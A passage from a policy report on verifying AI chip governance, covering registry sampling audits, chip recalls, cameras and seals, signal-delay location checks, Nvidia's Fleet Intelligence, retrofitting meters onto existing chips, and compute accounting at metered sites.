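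The formula assumes that an inspector always recognises a missing chip. If an inspector recognises one only half the time, f falls by half and the number of checks needed rises from 299 to about 600. The formula also assumes that the owner can't predict which chips the inspectors will choose. The owner should therefore submit a fixed list before the draw, and the verifier should treat a refusal to produce a chip as a discrepancy.

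Independence is harder to preserve, because inspectors will want to save on travel by checking many chips at each site. Suppose the world's chips are spread evenly over 1,000 sites, and 10,100 are missing from one of them. A team that checks 100 chips at each of 60 random sites has only a 6% chance of visiting that site. If the team instead drew 6,000 chips at random from the whole registry, it would have a 95% chance of selecting at least one missing chip.

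A discrepancy doesn't prove a violation. If 0.5% of entries contain honest mistakes, a sample of 5,990 will include about 30. Diverting 0.05% of the chips would add only about three more, which is well within the normal variation between samples. The verifier therefore can't judge the registry by counting errors and has to investigate each one to establish whether the chip can be found.

### Shavit's sampling calculation

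Shavit worked out a related sample size in 2023 for a different purpose. In that scheme, each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model in its memory, and inspectors look for a chip with evidence of a forbidden training run. The fraction f becomes the share of an owner's chips that hold such evidence. For a run that lasts as long as the period between inspections, that share is:

**f = [H ÷ (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−r × T))**

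H is the training limit in FLOP, a is the FLOP each chip performs per day, T is the length of the run in days, and C is the number of chips the owner has. The first bracket is the minimum number of chips needed for the run, calculated as before, as a share of the owner's chips. The last bracket is the chance that a chip used in the run saved at least one snapshot, if chips save an average of r per day.

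A violator would need at least 3,800 H100s working at full speed to complete a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. In a fleet of 100,000, that is 3.8%. At one snapshot every ten days, 95% of those chips would hold evidence, so f is 3.6%. Inspectors who want a 90% chance of finding at least one chip with evidence must examine about 63 chips a month, or roughly 770 a year. For a fleet of 10 million, Shavit calculates about 77,200 a year, so the number of chips to examine grows in proportion to the fleet. At realistic speeds the violator would need more chips, so inspectors could examine fewer.

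A violator might try to avoid detection by using fewer chips for longer. Shavit shows that this barely helps, because a run on a tenth as many chips goes through ten times as many rounds of inspection. In the cases examined, the chance of detection falls by less than 5%. Runs just over the limit are a larger gap, because a snapshot taken before a run reaches the limit does not prove a violation. The calculation therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. The verifier can correct for this by setting the working limit at half the legal one.

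Several owners could also each contribute a small share of their chips, perhaps on their government's orders. The verifier would then have to treat all of their chips as a single fleet. Shavit estimated that monitoring the whole world for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 232,000 checks a year, or 232 inspectors at 1,000 checks each. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. The estimate assumed hardware equal to 30 million H100s, but the real stock has probably passed that if recent growth continued. At 50 million, the same method would require almost 390 inspectors.

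Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reached a similar conclusion for a much larger hypothetical stock. Finding a violation that involved 10,000 to 100,000 of 2.5 billion chips would take between 58,000 and 580,000 checks a year. By Baker's rough estimate, IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year, plus 25,000 seals. Sampling therefore looks manageable, at least for large violations by owners who let inspectors in.

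### What each direction of audit tests

All these calculations assume that inspectors pick chips from a list, so they can't pick a chip that nobody registered. The company in the earlier example owned 20,000 H100s and kept 4,000 of them in an undeclared building. If it registered all 20,000 at its main site, a fifth of the entries would be false, and 14 random checks would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one. If it registered only the 16,000 at that site, inspectors could check every entry and find nothing wrong.

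Sampling from the list therefore tests correctness but not completeness. To test completeness, the audit has to start from something other than the registry.

| Direction | Starting point | Discrepancy | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| List to floor | An entry in the registry | The chip is not at its listed site | Correctness |
| Floor to list | A chip that inspectors find at a site | The registry has no matching entry | Completeness at the inspected site |
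| Factory records to list | The identifier of a chip that a factory made | The registry has no matching entry | Completeness for the monitored factories |

For floor-to-list checks, Baker proposes that inspectors count the chips in server rooms and read the identifiers on some of them. They would also look for chips in rooms that supposedly contain none, and compare the building with its declared plans. Meanwhile, a colleague would watch the exits so nobody could remove hardware. Inspectors should choose racks by walking the floor rather than by consulting the owner's equipment database, since an owner who left a rack out of the registry would probably leave it out of the database too.

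These checks are useful even at familiar sites, as Iraq's programme at a regularly inspected site showed. But they cover only the buildings inspectors enter, and inspecting undeclared sites requires separate powers.

Factory records cover more chips because they include them regardless of where they went. If the factory records and the registry are both electronic, a computer can compare every identifier, so this check needs no sampling. Sampling is useful for testing the factory's own records, for example by following some chips from the production line to their owners. Belfield suggests random audits along the whole route from factories to data centres, and thinks they would probably catch large-scale diversion without examining every chip or seller.

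Following the paperwork is harder once chips reach resellers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, note that only a few large distributors handle Nvidia's chips, but these distributors supply many small resellers around the world. They rate paper checks as the least effective way to verify a chip's location because companies can forge documents or hide behind complicated ownership.

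Factory checks and list-to-floor checks are much stronger together than separately. If the registry contains every chip the factories made, and every listed chip is at its listed site, no chips are left for a hidden data centre. Baker's proposed system relies partly on this argument and adds checks for undeclared factories and production. The argument fails for chips from unmonitored factories and for old chips with incomplete production records, so the audit can cover those chips only as completely as the baseline count does.

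### Serial-number inspections

The simplest list-to-floor check is to visit a data centre and read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips. Avellar and Grunewald think US officials or accredited private auditors could introduce such inspections for exported chips within about a year. The company would first send its inventory, a map of its racks and records of the chips' arrival. Inspectors would then compare the serial numbers with those records, photograph the equipment and report any discrepancies.

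American officials don't have a good list of chips to check a site against. According to Avellar and Grunewald, export filings show cumulative shipments rather than what a site contains today, and the general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. An inspector without serial numbers can notice that a building is too small for the number of chips it supposedly contains, but would miss smaller discrepancies.

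Shavit suggests that owners who don't want inspectors in their data centres could send the selected chips to a neutral site, after removing any storage that holds confidential data. At either location, the inspectors would confirm each chip's identifier and look for physical signs of tampering.

An owner might present a replica or a different chip under a missing chip's number, as US prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test that equipment works, examine its labels for tampering, and check company representatives against a list of names supplied in advance. A stronger safeguard is to turn the chip on and have it sign a new request with its secret key. This takes longer than reading a label, so inspectors could use it for a smaller sample.

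Owners might also claim that a requested chip has just left for another site. Baker suggests requiring every site to keep chips for a minimum period after they arrive, so that an inspector has time to select them.

### Recalling chips at random

A verifier can have chips sent in for inspection instead of travelling to them. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS, the US export-control agency, select serial numbers at random and order the owners to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Owners would have 24 to 48 hours to send them through an established carrier. Staff would examine each chip and return it. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation.

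This method suits the sampling formula because a verifier can draw from the whole registry without making thousands of separate visits. That avoids choosing a few sites and missing the important one. The short deadline makes it likely that the chip was already in the country when the request arrived. Somebody could still have flown it in from a neighbouring country, so the carrier's record of where the parcel was shipped from is important evidence.

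The burden on owners looks small, because recalling 5,990 chips from a stock of 20.2 million would affect only 0.03% of them. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year, or about 15 times that share. The centre's rate is uncertain because it represents fewer than five chips a year, and it is much lower than the 5% failure rate implied by the older evidence that CNAS used. BIS could also lend owners replacements while their chips were away.

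The burden on the verifier is greater. The receiving offices would need secure storage and staff who can recognise counterfeit chips, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. Recall also depends on a registry of owners, which the United States has not yet built. And because every request starts with a registered serial number, the verifier would learn nothing about unregistered chips even if owners returned every chip requested.

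International use would be harder. A company that wants to keep buying Nvidia's chips has a reason to send a few to an American embassy. A rival government would probably insist on a neutral office, and it might refuse to let chips that had processed military data leave the country.

### Cameras and seals

An inspection shows where a chip was on one day, and cameras and seals can show whether it stays there until the next visit. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-technology system in which inspectors count the chips at a data centre and then install cameras to check that they stay there. Governments could start this immediately, without waiting for new chips, but they would have to give foreign inspectors physical access.

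A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the inspector closed it. Seals suit chips in storage, which nobody routinely needs to handle. They are less practical on working servers, because technicians would have to break them for repairs and somebody would then have to inspect the server again.

Cameras interfere less with maintenance, but the verifier has to know that the footage is real. The IAEA puts its cameras in housings that reveal tampering. For data centres, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that each camera sign its footage with a built-in certificate and be within another camera's view. They also suggest laser scanners, which some nuclear facilities use to detect movement around guarded items. Anyone faking the record would then have to deceive several independent systems at once.

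Where fixed cameras are impractical, an employee can carry a camera through the building while a remote auditor gives directions. The auditor might ask the employee to open a particular rack or hold up a code, which makes it harder to substitute a recorded or AI-generated video. Avellar and Grunewald rate both kinds of video inspection as moderately effective, below an in-person visit. Because the auditor can choose which racks to see, they could also do a limited floor-to-list check, but only in rooms they know about.

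### Locating chips by signal delay

Location verification replaces the visit with a measurement. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends a chip an unpredictable request. The chip signs it with its secret key and replies, and the server measures the total time. No signal can travel faster than light, so the reply sets a limit on the distance between them:

**maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2**

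Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second in a vacuum and about 200,000 in ordinary optical fibre. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows at most 150 kilometres between the two endpoints in a vacuum, or 100 kilometres through fibre.

Suppose an exporter sold a chip to a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server in Singapore receives a valid reply after 3 milliseconds. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip must be within 450 kilometres of the server. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds, so the chip can't be there unless somebody has stolen its key or tampered with the server.

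A slow reply is much less informative. If it takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen, or in Johor behind a congested network. The total also includes the time the chip takes to sign the request, which loosens the limit on its distance. Measurements from several servers narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

Satellite navigation signals are too weak to penetrate data-centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Signal delay also reveals less about the customer than satellite navigation does, because it gives only an approximate area.

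Engineers have demonstrated the method with H100s. Transformer reports that the demonstration used ordinary servers rented from Google, which suggests that a verifier might not have to build its own network. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary. They estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and that 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Neither account gives the accuracy with which the prototype located the chips.

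The best claimed accuracy for locating a chip seems to be about 20 miles (32 kilometres), which Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) attributes to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Light takes only about a third of a millisecond to travel that far and back through fibre, so small network delays can easily spoil the measurement. This accuracy is enough to show that a chip is in Malaysia rather than China, but not to distinguish a registered data centre from an undeclared building across town, as an AI training rule would require.

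Avellar and Grunewald warn that owners could distort the measurements by lengthening delays, or by using unusually fast connections to make a chip appear closer to a server than it is. A verifier can limit the second problem by calculating distances at the speed of light rather than at typical internet speeds, but this makes the result less precise. Placing many servers near high-risk countries and requiring owners to register each chip at a specific site would also help.

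### Interpreting a missing reply

A chip can reply only when it is installed, switched on and connected to a network. Chips in warehouses, on ships or in data centres isolated from the internet for security can't reply, and neither can broken chips. This is a serious weakness for export controls because smuggling typically happens while chips are in transit, according to Transformer. By the time a verifier expects the first reply, the chips may already be in another country.

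A missing reply doesn't prove diversion, but the verifier shouldn't ignore it. The registry could set a deadline for each chip's first reply, based on the chip's shipping date and the buyer's construction schedule. If a chip missed its deadline, the owner would have to explain the delay, and the verifier could add the chip to the list for inspection or recall.

This would make sampling far more efficient. Suppose 99% of the 20.2 million chips reply from approved places, leaving 202,000 that don't. If 10,100 of the listed chips are missing, they make up 5% of that group. About 60 random checks in the group would then give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, compared with 5,990 checks across the whole registry. Auditors would still need to check some chips that do reply, in case somebody has stolen a missing chip's key.

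### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the company presented it in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. A program on the customer's servers collects data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The program's code is public, and the program can read data from the chips but not change how they work.

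The data include power use, temperature, hardware configuration and network delay. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a Vietnamese report based on an article in *The Register*, explains that a certificate built into each GPU signs the data. Nvidia or American officials can then compare the chip's apparent location with the site on its export licence.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool is free and that Nvidia presented the requirement as a way to combat possible smuggling. Customers can use it to show BIS auditors what equipment they have and where it is, and Nvidia also plans to keep inspecting customers' sites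 after delivery. According to Voltgrid News, the company gave no start date. Congress is separately considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for exported chips.

The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Even if all were B200s, 100,000 GPUs would be only about 1.2% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that capacity has grown since. The new requirement will raise the share, but it doesn't apply to American cloud companies, which own most of the world's AI chips.

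Older chips may also provide weaker evidence. TecnoAndroid reports that the software works with the H100's generation and the next two, but can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only for the two newer generations. The H100 demonstration suggests that the limit is in Nvidia's software rather than the chip, so an update might remove it.

A government would also have to decide how far to trust a seller to audit its own customers. Nvidia loses sales if it finds that a large buyer has diverted chips. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion, although Transformer listed several reported cases. By December 2026, according to headlines on CafeF, he had acknowledged that some chips had reached China. An independent verifier could reduce this conflict of interest by running its own landmark servers and choosing which chips to inspect.

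Nvidia's shipping records would remain essential, because chips that a buyer diverts before installation would never run the software that sends data to Fleet Intelligence. The only evidence that those chips existed might be an entry in the seller's accounts.

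## Adding meters to chips already in use

Almost every chip in use today was made without a meter. A registry backed by audits can establish where these chips are, but only a meter can show what they are computing. Gomes, who favours governing AI through hardware, counts these older chips among the unsolved problems of the transition.

Under mandatory instrumentation, an owner may not run a covered chip after a set deadline unless it has a working meter. For existing hardware, somebody has to choose a meter that suits the chip, check that nobody has already tampered with the machine, fit the meter, test it and add it to the registry. Owners could comply by updating the firmware, fitting devices outside the chip, sealing the server or buying new chips. The rule also needs a provision for chips for which none of these options is practical.

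### Firmware updates

An update to a chip's firmware, the low-level code that runs inside it, could add a meter without anyone touching the chip. This method suits chips that have secure boot and also have rollback protection, which stops an owner from reinstalling older firmware. Scher and Thiergart report that Nvidia's H100 appears to have rollback protection, but that the protection is probably not secure enough for this purpose.

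Existing chips also have processors that could run the new code. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites reports that each Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 small control processors, some of which can access everything in the GPU, including its memory.

Part of the record can come from Confidential Computing, Nvidia's system for protecting data while a chip is using it. When the machine starts, secret keys in its main processor and GPU sign a list of the software it has loaded. Another key then signs any code and data that the developer loads for training. An auditor can compare these signatures with the developer's own logs.

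An owner could avoid leaving such a record by running different software. An operating licence addresses this problem. The new firmware lets the chip run for a fixed time or number of FLOP, then stops it until a regulator signs another licence. The regulator signs only after seeing satisfactory records for the previous period. A chip with no internet connection can receive the licence on a physical drive.

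In April 2025, Confidential Computing on Nvidia's chips worked only within a single server, so it could not document a large training run. Nvidia also did not claim that it would withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Some chips will accept unauthorised firmware if an attacker disturbs their power supply while they check the manufacturer's signature. Scher and Thiergart think licences on existing chips are very unlikely to withstand attacks by a state, although cameras and other ways of revealing tampering might make them effective.

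The manufacturer has to write and sign the update, and a chip will keep working as before if its owner never installs it. A regulator would therefore need the registry to identify chips that had never requested a licence.

### Network taps and sensors

Devices outside the chip work with a much wider range of hardware, including chips whose manufacturer won't help. The feasibility of a network tap depends more on the cables than on the chips. In an optical fibre, a simple splitter can divert some of the light to a recorder while the rest continues to its destination. Copper cables, which connect chips over a few metres inside a rack, don't allow this. Either the tap must read the electrical signal and resend it, which adds a delay, or the maker of the network switch must build in a way to copy the traffic. nacicankaya expects both approaches to be costly and complex (*The Fundamentals and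 Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, research note, updated April 2026).

A tap where cables leave the building records the instructions that go in and the results that come out. Taps inside the building can also record data passing between chips, but they don't record data that stays below their level in the network. A tap between racks, for example, would not record data exchanged among the 72 GPUs in an Nvidia NVL72 rack. If those GPUs are B200s, they have about as much computing power as 180 H100s and could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over five months at 40% utilisation.

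To protect trade secrets, the tap can store the time, the addressing information and a hash of each message. The owner keeps the messages and produces them if the verifier asks. Similar equipment already records traffic for automated trading at the German stock exchange, so the components are not new. But nacicankaya lists unresolved questions, including whether the light will be strong enough without an amplifier after the tap splits it, and whether factories can make enough secure taps. Taps also fail if an owner routes traffic around them or hides information in parts of the traffic that nobody checks, so inspectors have to trace the cables and examine the devices.

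Sensors for power use and other physical signs of activity are easier to attach. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that making enough sensors for a few million chips could take many months or a couple of years, and the stock of chips is now much larger. Baker and colleagues write that sensor-based checks would probably require separate trusted clusters to analyse the evidence, in which case a retrofit would have to include building those clusters.

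### Sealed servers

A sealed server combines a new monitoring device with protection against tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing an AI chip, its memory and a guarantee processor inside one enclosure. The guarantee processor would sit between the chip and the outside world, inspect the data passing through and issue signed statements about the work. A statement might confirm that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the exact number of operations.

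Technicians could add the processor to an existing server through a spare expansion slot, but the owner might be able to falsify data on its way from the chip's memory to the slot. The version of Confidential Computing that Petrie and Aarne examined also prevents outside devices from reading that memory directly. Petrie and Aarne see more promise in replacing the server's network card, which handles all traffic between the server and the wider network. Amazon already fits its own network cards to Nvidia's rack systems, which suggests the replacement is practical.

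A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that somebody has opened it, which may be enough if they can visit and the owner fears being caught. A tamper-responsive enclosure erases the secret keys or permanently disables the chip when it detects an intrusion. This response is necessary if the device must enforce a rule against an owner who no longer cares about being caught, but a false alarm could destroy expensive equipment.

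Companies already sell small tamper-responsive devices for protecting cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne found four with the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American security standard, and no public reports of anyone breaking them. Sealing an AI server is harder because cooling and fast data links have to pass through the enclosure. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports only limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security.

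Repairs would also affect the choice of enclosure. If 5% of chips fail each year, the higher of the two rates mentioned earlier, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have between three and four failures a year, and an eight-chip server would have one about every two and a half years. Sealing whole racks takes fewer enclosures, but technicians would open each one much more often, and a trusted person would have to supervise and reseal it every time.

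### Replacement with new chips

Manufacturers could build the guarantee processor into the AI chip itself. Signals that stay inside a chip are much harder to alter than signals passing through a cable. Factories would also make both parts together, so nobody could divert an AI chip before it had a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne expect this approach to provide the best security and the fullest access to data.

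Replacement suits any owner who is ready to buy new hardware, but if the owner sells the old chip to someone outside the scheme, the number of unmetered chips stays the same. A replacement rule therefore has to require proof that the old chip has gone to a monitored site or a destruction facility.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to change all the leading chip designs. They add 2.7 to 3.9 years for a new generation to displace the previous one in frontier development, based on an analysis by Epoch AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers begin serious work. Scher and Thiergart estimate two to five years, including the time for new chips to saturate the stock.

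### How long a retrofit would take

Most of the lead times below are rough estimates of development time that Scher and Thiergart gave in November 2024. The figures for network taps come from nacicankaya.

| Option | Chips it suits | Lead time | Known upfront cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licence | Chips with secure boot and rollback protection | 1–3 years | No new hardware, but no published total |
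| Network taps | Any chips on links that a tap can reach | Parts for optical links exist; copper needs at least a year before manufacturing | Under 0.01% of data-centre cost at the edge; 0.2–1.5% inside |
| Power and other sensors | Nearly all data-centre chips | 1–3 years, plus mass production | No published total |
| Sealed server with guarantee processor | Servers that technicians can modify | 1–3 years | No published total |
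| New chips | Any chips the owner can replace | 2–5 years, or 3.7–7.9 in Petrie and Aarne's estimate | About $30,000 for an H100 |

A retrofit that took one to two years would fall within the range for sealed servers, but that timeline depends on several favourable assumptions. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years before fitting it to existing chips. Finishing the whole programme in that time would require factories to prepare for mass production during testing, inspectors to have immediate access to data centres, and the verifier to know where the chips were. Scher and Thiergart treat tracking existing chips as a separate task that governments should start early, so their estimate for the device doesn't include the time needed to find the chips.

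Installing the meters need not take long. If the world has 20 million H100s in eight-chip servers, there are 2.5 million servers to modify. A thousand teams could finish in a year if each modified and tested ten servers a day for 250 days. A stock of 50 million chips would require 2,500 teams. A large industry could manage this, so a shortage of secure devices is more likely to cause delay than a shortage of technicians. But if 5% of the 20 million chips are untracked, the programme would miss a million of them, however quickly the teams worked.

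### What happens if only new chips have meters

A government could avoid the trouble of retrofitting by requiring meters only on new chips. If total stock grows by a factor of g each year, and every addition has a working meter, then before any retirements:

**unmetered share after t years = 1 ÷ gᵗ**

If the stock doubles every year, half of it is unmetered after one year and a quarter after two. Epoch AI's figures imply faster growth, by a factor of 2.5 to 3 a year, so the table includes those rates too. The table starts with 20 million unmetered H100-equivalents.

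| Years after the rule starts | Unmetered share if stock doubles yearly | If it grows 2.5-fold | If it triples | Unmetered amount before retirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20 million |
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 33% | 20 million |
| 2 | 25% | 16% | 11% | 20 million |
| 3 | 12.5% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 20 million |
| 4 | 6.3% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 20 million |

The right-hand column doesn't change, because adding metered chips does nothing to the old ones. Whether this matters depends on the rule. If a government wants to monitor only the largest training runs, and those keep growing with the stock, old chips gradually become less useful for evading the rule. If it wants to prevent any unlicensed run above 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,200 old H100s are still enough to complete one in 90 days.

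Retirements help, but most are years away. Because the stock tripled in 2025, about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. Those newer chips would all still be running at the end of 2027 if every chip lasted exactly three years, the low end of Epoch AI's range, and at the end of 2030 if every chip lasted six years, the high end.

Waiting for built-in meters also increases the number of chips without them. If the stock reaches 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 and then doubles each year, a two-year wait for the first metered chips would leave 200 million without meters. Petrie and Aarne doubt that recent growth can continue indefinitely, because AI would begin to use a large share of the world's electricity. Slower growth would leave fewer unmetered chips when the first metered ones arrive, but the unmetered share of the total would take longer to fall.

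Retrofitting reduces the number of unmetered chips, but if technicians fitted meters to 90% of a 20-million-chip stock, 2 million would remain unmetered. That is still more than 600 times the number needed for the 90-day run, so the rule has to specify what happens to them.

### Chips that cannot carry a meter

Some chips will lack suitable security features, sit in servers with no room for another device or come from manufacturers that refuse to help. Suppose a company has 300 unmetered A100s, which are together equivalent to about 100 H100s. Running continuously at 40% utilisation, they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than ten months.

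Scher and colleagues would require the company to move these chips to monitored facilities, because together they exceed the draft agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside such facilities. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips there while governments developed secure on-chip mechanisms that would require fewer inspections. The move can begin before the meters are ready. Chips could disappear on the way, so the verifier should seal each shipment and compare the identifiers at both ends.

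Smaller owners may resist if moving the hardware disrupts their work. Scher and Thiergart suggest tax incentives or help with infrastructure for universities and small companies that place their chips in large data centres. They recommend against using sensitive military sites, where foreign inspectors would have trouble getting access.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a less disruptive system. Inspectors would visit registered sites at random to check that unmetered chips were still there and were not part of a powerful unregistered cluster. An international body could limit the size of unmetered clusters, lower the limit if supervision proved inadequate, or prohibit some clusters. The company with 300 A100s might then be able to keep them in a regulated data centre without adding a meter. But occasional visits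 show much less about how the chips are used than continuous records do, so the permitted clusters would have to be small.

Another possibility is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links would have enough bandwidth for a model's text answers but not for conventional large-scale training. They think operators could introduce this with modified networking equipment in one to two years, and inspectors could check it without reading any code. The restriction could interfere with generating images or video, and it would become less reliable as low-bandwidth training methods improved.

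If neither supervision nor restricted links provide enough assurance, the owner can switch the chips off. An inspector might confirm this from the building's power use or heat, or use cameras to check that particular servers stay unplugged. Chips removed from the racks, power and cooling they need are easy to recognise as idle. But the owner loses the use of the hardware, and cutting power to an entire building could interrupt unrelated services. Scher and Thiergart see switching off mainly as a measure for emergencies or transitions.

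Verified switch-off also has to continue for as long as the chips exist. Ten thousand idle H100s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP within 29 days of being turned back on. Quarterly inspections would be too infrequent to catch this, so a store of that size would need continuous cameras, seals or much more frequent visits.

Destruction ends that obligation, but nobody can reverse it if the rule changes or the chips later prove harmless. It makes most sense for old chips that are worth less than the cost of monitoring them. A government could compensate owners so that they have less reason to sell their chips secretly. Buying and destroying the company's 300 A100s at a hypothetical $5,000 each would cost $1.5 million, plus the cost of verifying their destruction.

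### Objections about cost

Data-centre owners could reasonably object to paying for equipment that mainly benefits a regulator. For a $10 billion data centre, nacicankaya estimates that taps at the edge would cost less than $1 million, while taps inside would cost between $20 million and $150 million. Installation might also interrupt work. A $10 billion site costs about $5.5 million a day when spread evenly over five years, so closing all of it for a week would waste another $38 million. Operators could reduce that loss by working on a few racks at a time or combining the installation with ordinary maintenance.

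Sealed servers are harder to assess because their costs are unknown. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that owners would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% under ordinary conditions, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with high-level support. For the same site, those increases would be $100–200 million, $500 million and $2 billion. These figures are design targets and don't show that anyone can build a secure enclosure at those prices.

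*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that governments might apply export controls to fewer countries if they were confident in their ability to monitor chips. Manufacturers could then sell to more customers. Some owners might benefit too, but the gains would go mainly to sellers and future buyers, while a company that already owned its chips would pay for the retrofit.

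O'Gara and colleagues also warn that these mechanisms could give governments new means of surveillance. A meter can reduce this danger by sending only a signed result, such as whether the work complied with a limit. That protects commercial data but doesn't settle who may change what the meter checks. A law that requires meters to enforce training limits should therefore prevent officials from quietly using them to examine other lawful work.

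### Objections about security

Baker and colleagues expect that, until research makes substantial progress, prepared violators will be able to get around both on-chip features and outside devices. This is a serious objection to relying on an early retrofit, especially against states that can study the devices for years. Petrie and Aarne think software records backed by today's chip security might be good enough for domestic rules, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat them.

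An enclosure doesn't have to resist every attack if a violator would need to break thousands of them and doing so leaves visible evidence. Suppose a state owns 100,000 sealed H100s and has to tamper with 3,200 of them to carry out a forbidden run in 90 days. If inspectors can always recognise the tampering, checking 93 random chips gives them a 95% chance of finding at least one that was tampered with.

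Researchers sometimes find flaws in the security features of high-performance processors that an attacker can exploit remotely. If one such flaw affected every chip, a violator might use it to disable thousands of firmware meters without leaving physical evidence for an inspector to find. Separate power sensors or network taps would help, because the violator would have to defeat them too.

The reply is also weaker for rules that protect a single secret. Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker may need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model, but many to carry out a large forbidden training run. Governments could therefore use imperfect meters to enforce training limits before relying on them to protect models.

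### Objections about suppliers

A state may also fear that a foreign manufacturer has hidden a way to spy on its chips or shut them down. This fear is especially understandable when chips need operating licences, because whoever controls the licences can stop the chips. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Such suspicions show why a state might refuse to accept a supplier's assurances.

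Publishing the guarantee processor's design would let other governments check it for hidden functions and scan randomly chosen devices to confirm that the factory had followed it. This works better for software and processor logic than for enclosures, because physical security is a less mature science and experts cannot prove an enclosure secure in the same way. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that rival states might have to design a new enclosure together and justify every choice.

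States that can't cooperate that closely could use duplicate processors. Each bloc would supply one, and the device would work only when their outputs matched. Neither bloc could approve forbidden work alone, but either could stop the chip by making its processor's output differ. Petrie and Aarne describe a version with three processors that follows the majority, which would prevent one faulty or hostile processor from stopping the chip. In an example from Aarne and Petrie, duplication raises the extra cost from 5% to 10%. They also note that the parts comparing the outputs would still need an enclosure that everyone trusted.

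Rival blocs could instead make the enclosures for each other's chips, since each would want its rival's enclosures to be hard to break. Aarne and Petrie don't recommend this for guarantee processors, because a hidden flaw could let one bloc restrict the other's computing.

Network taps offer owners a simpler safeguard, because the owner can put a splitter on the cable leaving the tap and record everything it sends to the verifier. The owner can then repeat the tap's calculations to check that it sent only the agreed information. Owners could therefore accept a tap even when only the verifier trusts the processor inside it. The lack of a licence or shut-off function would also remove one of their main reasons to refuse.

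## Detecting unreported work at metered sites

A site can have a working meter on every listed chip and still do work that the verifier does not know about. The building may contain unlisted machines. Chips that the operator reported as idle may have been running, and a job labelled as a climate simulation may have trained a language model. The site may also exchange data with unmetered machines elsewhere, so that permitted work in the building contributes to a forbidden project outside it. Inspectors can count the chips on the floor, but they cannot tell from a count what any chip is computing.

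### Accounting for chip time

Compute accounting is a check on everything the chips in a known building did. The verifier estimates how much they could have done, subtracts the work it has confirmed, and examines what is left:

**unexplained work = work the chips could have done − declared work that the verifier has confirmed**

If the remainder is small, the site can't have hosted a large undeclared project. To confirm declared training, the verifier picks two consecutive saved copies of the model, repeats the training between them and compares the result with the second copy. To confirm declared inference, it reruns a random sample of queries.

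Estimating what the chips could have done is harder. Baker and colleagues report that a chip's utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. A chip that was busy all month may therefore have done very little computation. They describe three ways to make the estimate.

| Method | What the verifier measures | How it accounts for declared work | Main difficulty |
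|---|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient work | Hours each chip was active, from electricity meters on the servers | Divides declared operations by the most a chip could realistically do in an hour | An honest but inefficient operator seems to have spare time |
| Estimate operations from sensors | Power draw and other physical readings | Counts declared operations, with an allowance for repeated ones | The energy used per operation varies |
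| Match physical signatures | Active hours, and the pattern of power or data traffic over time | Counts the hours whose pattern fits a confirmed job | A shorter job might produce the same pattern |

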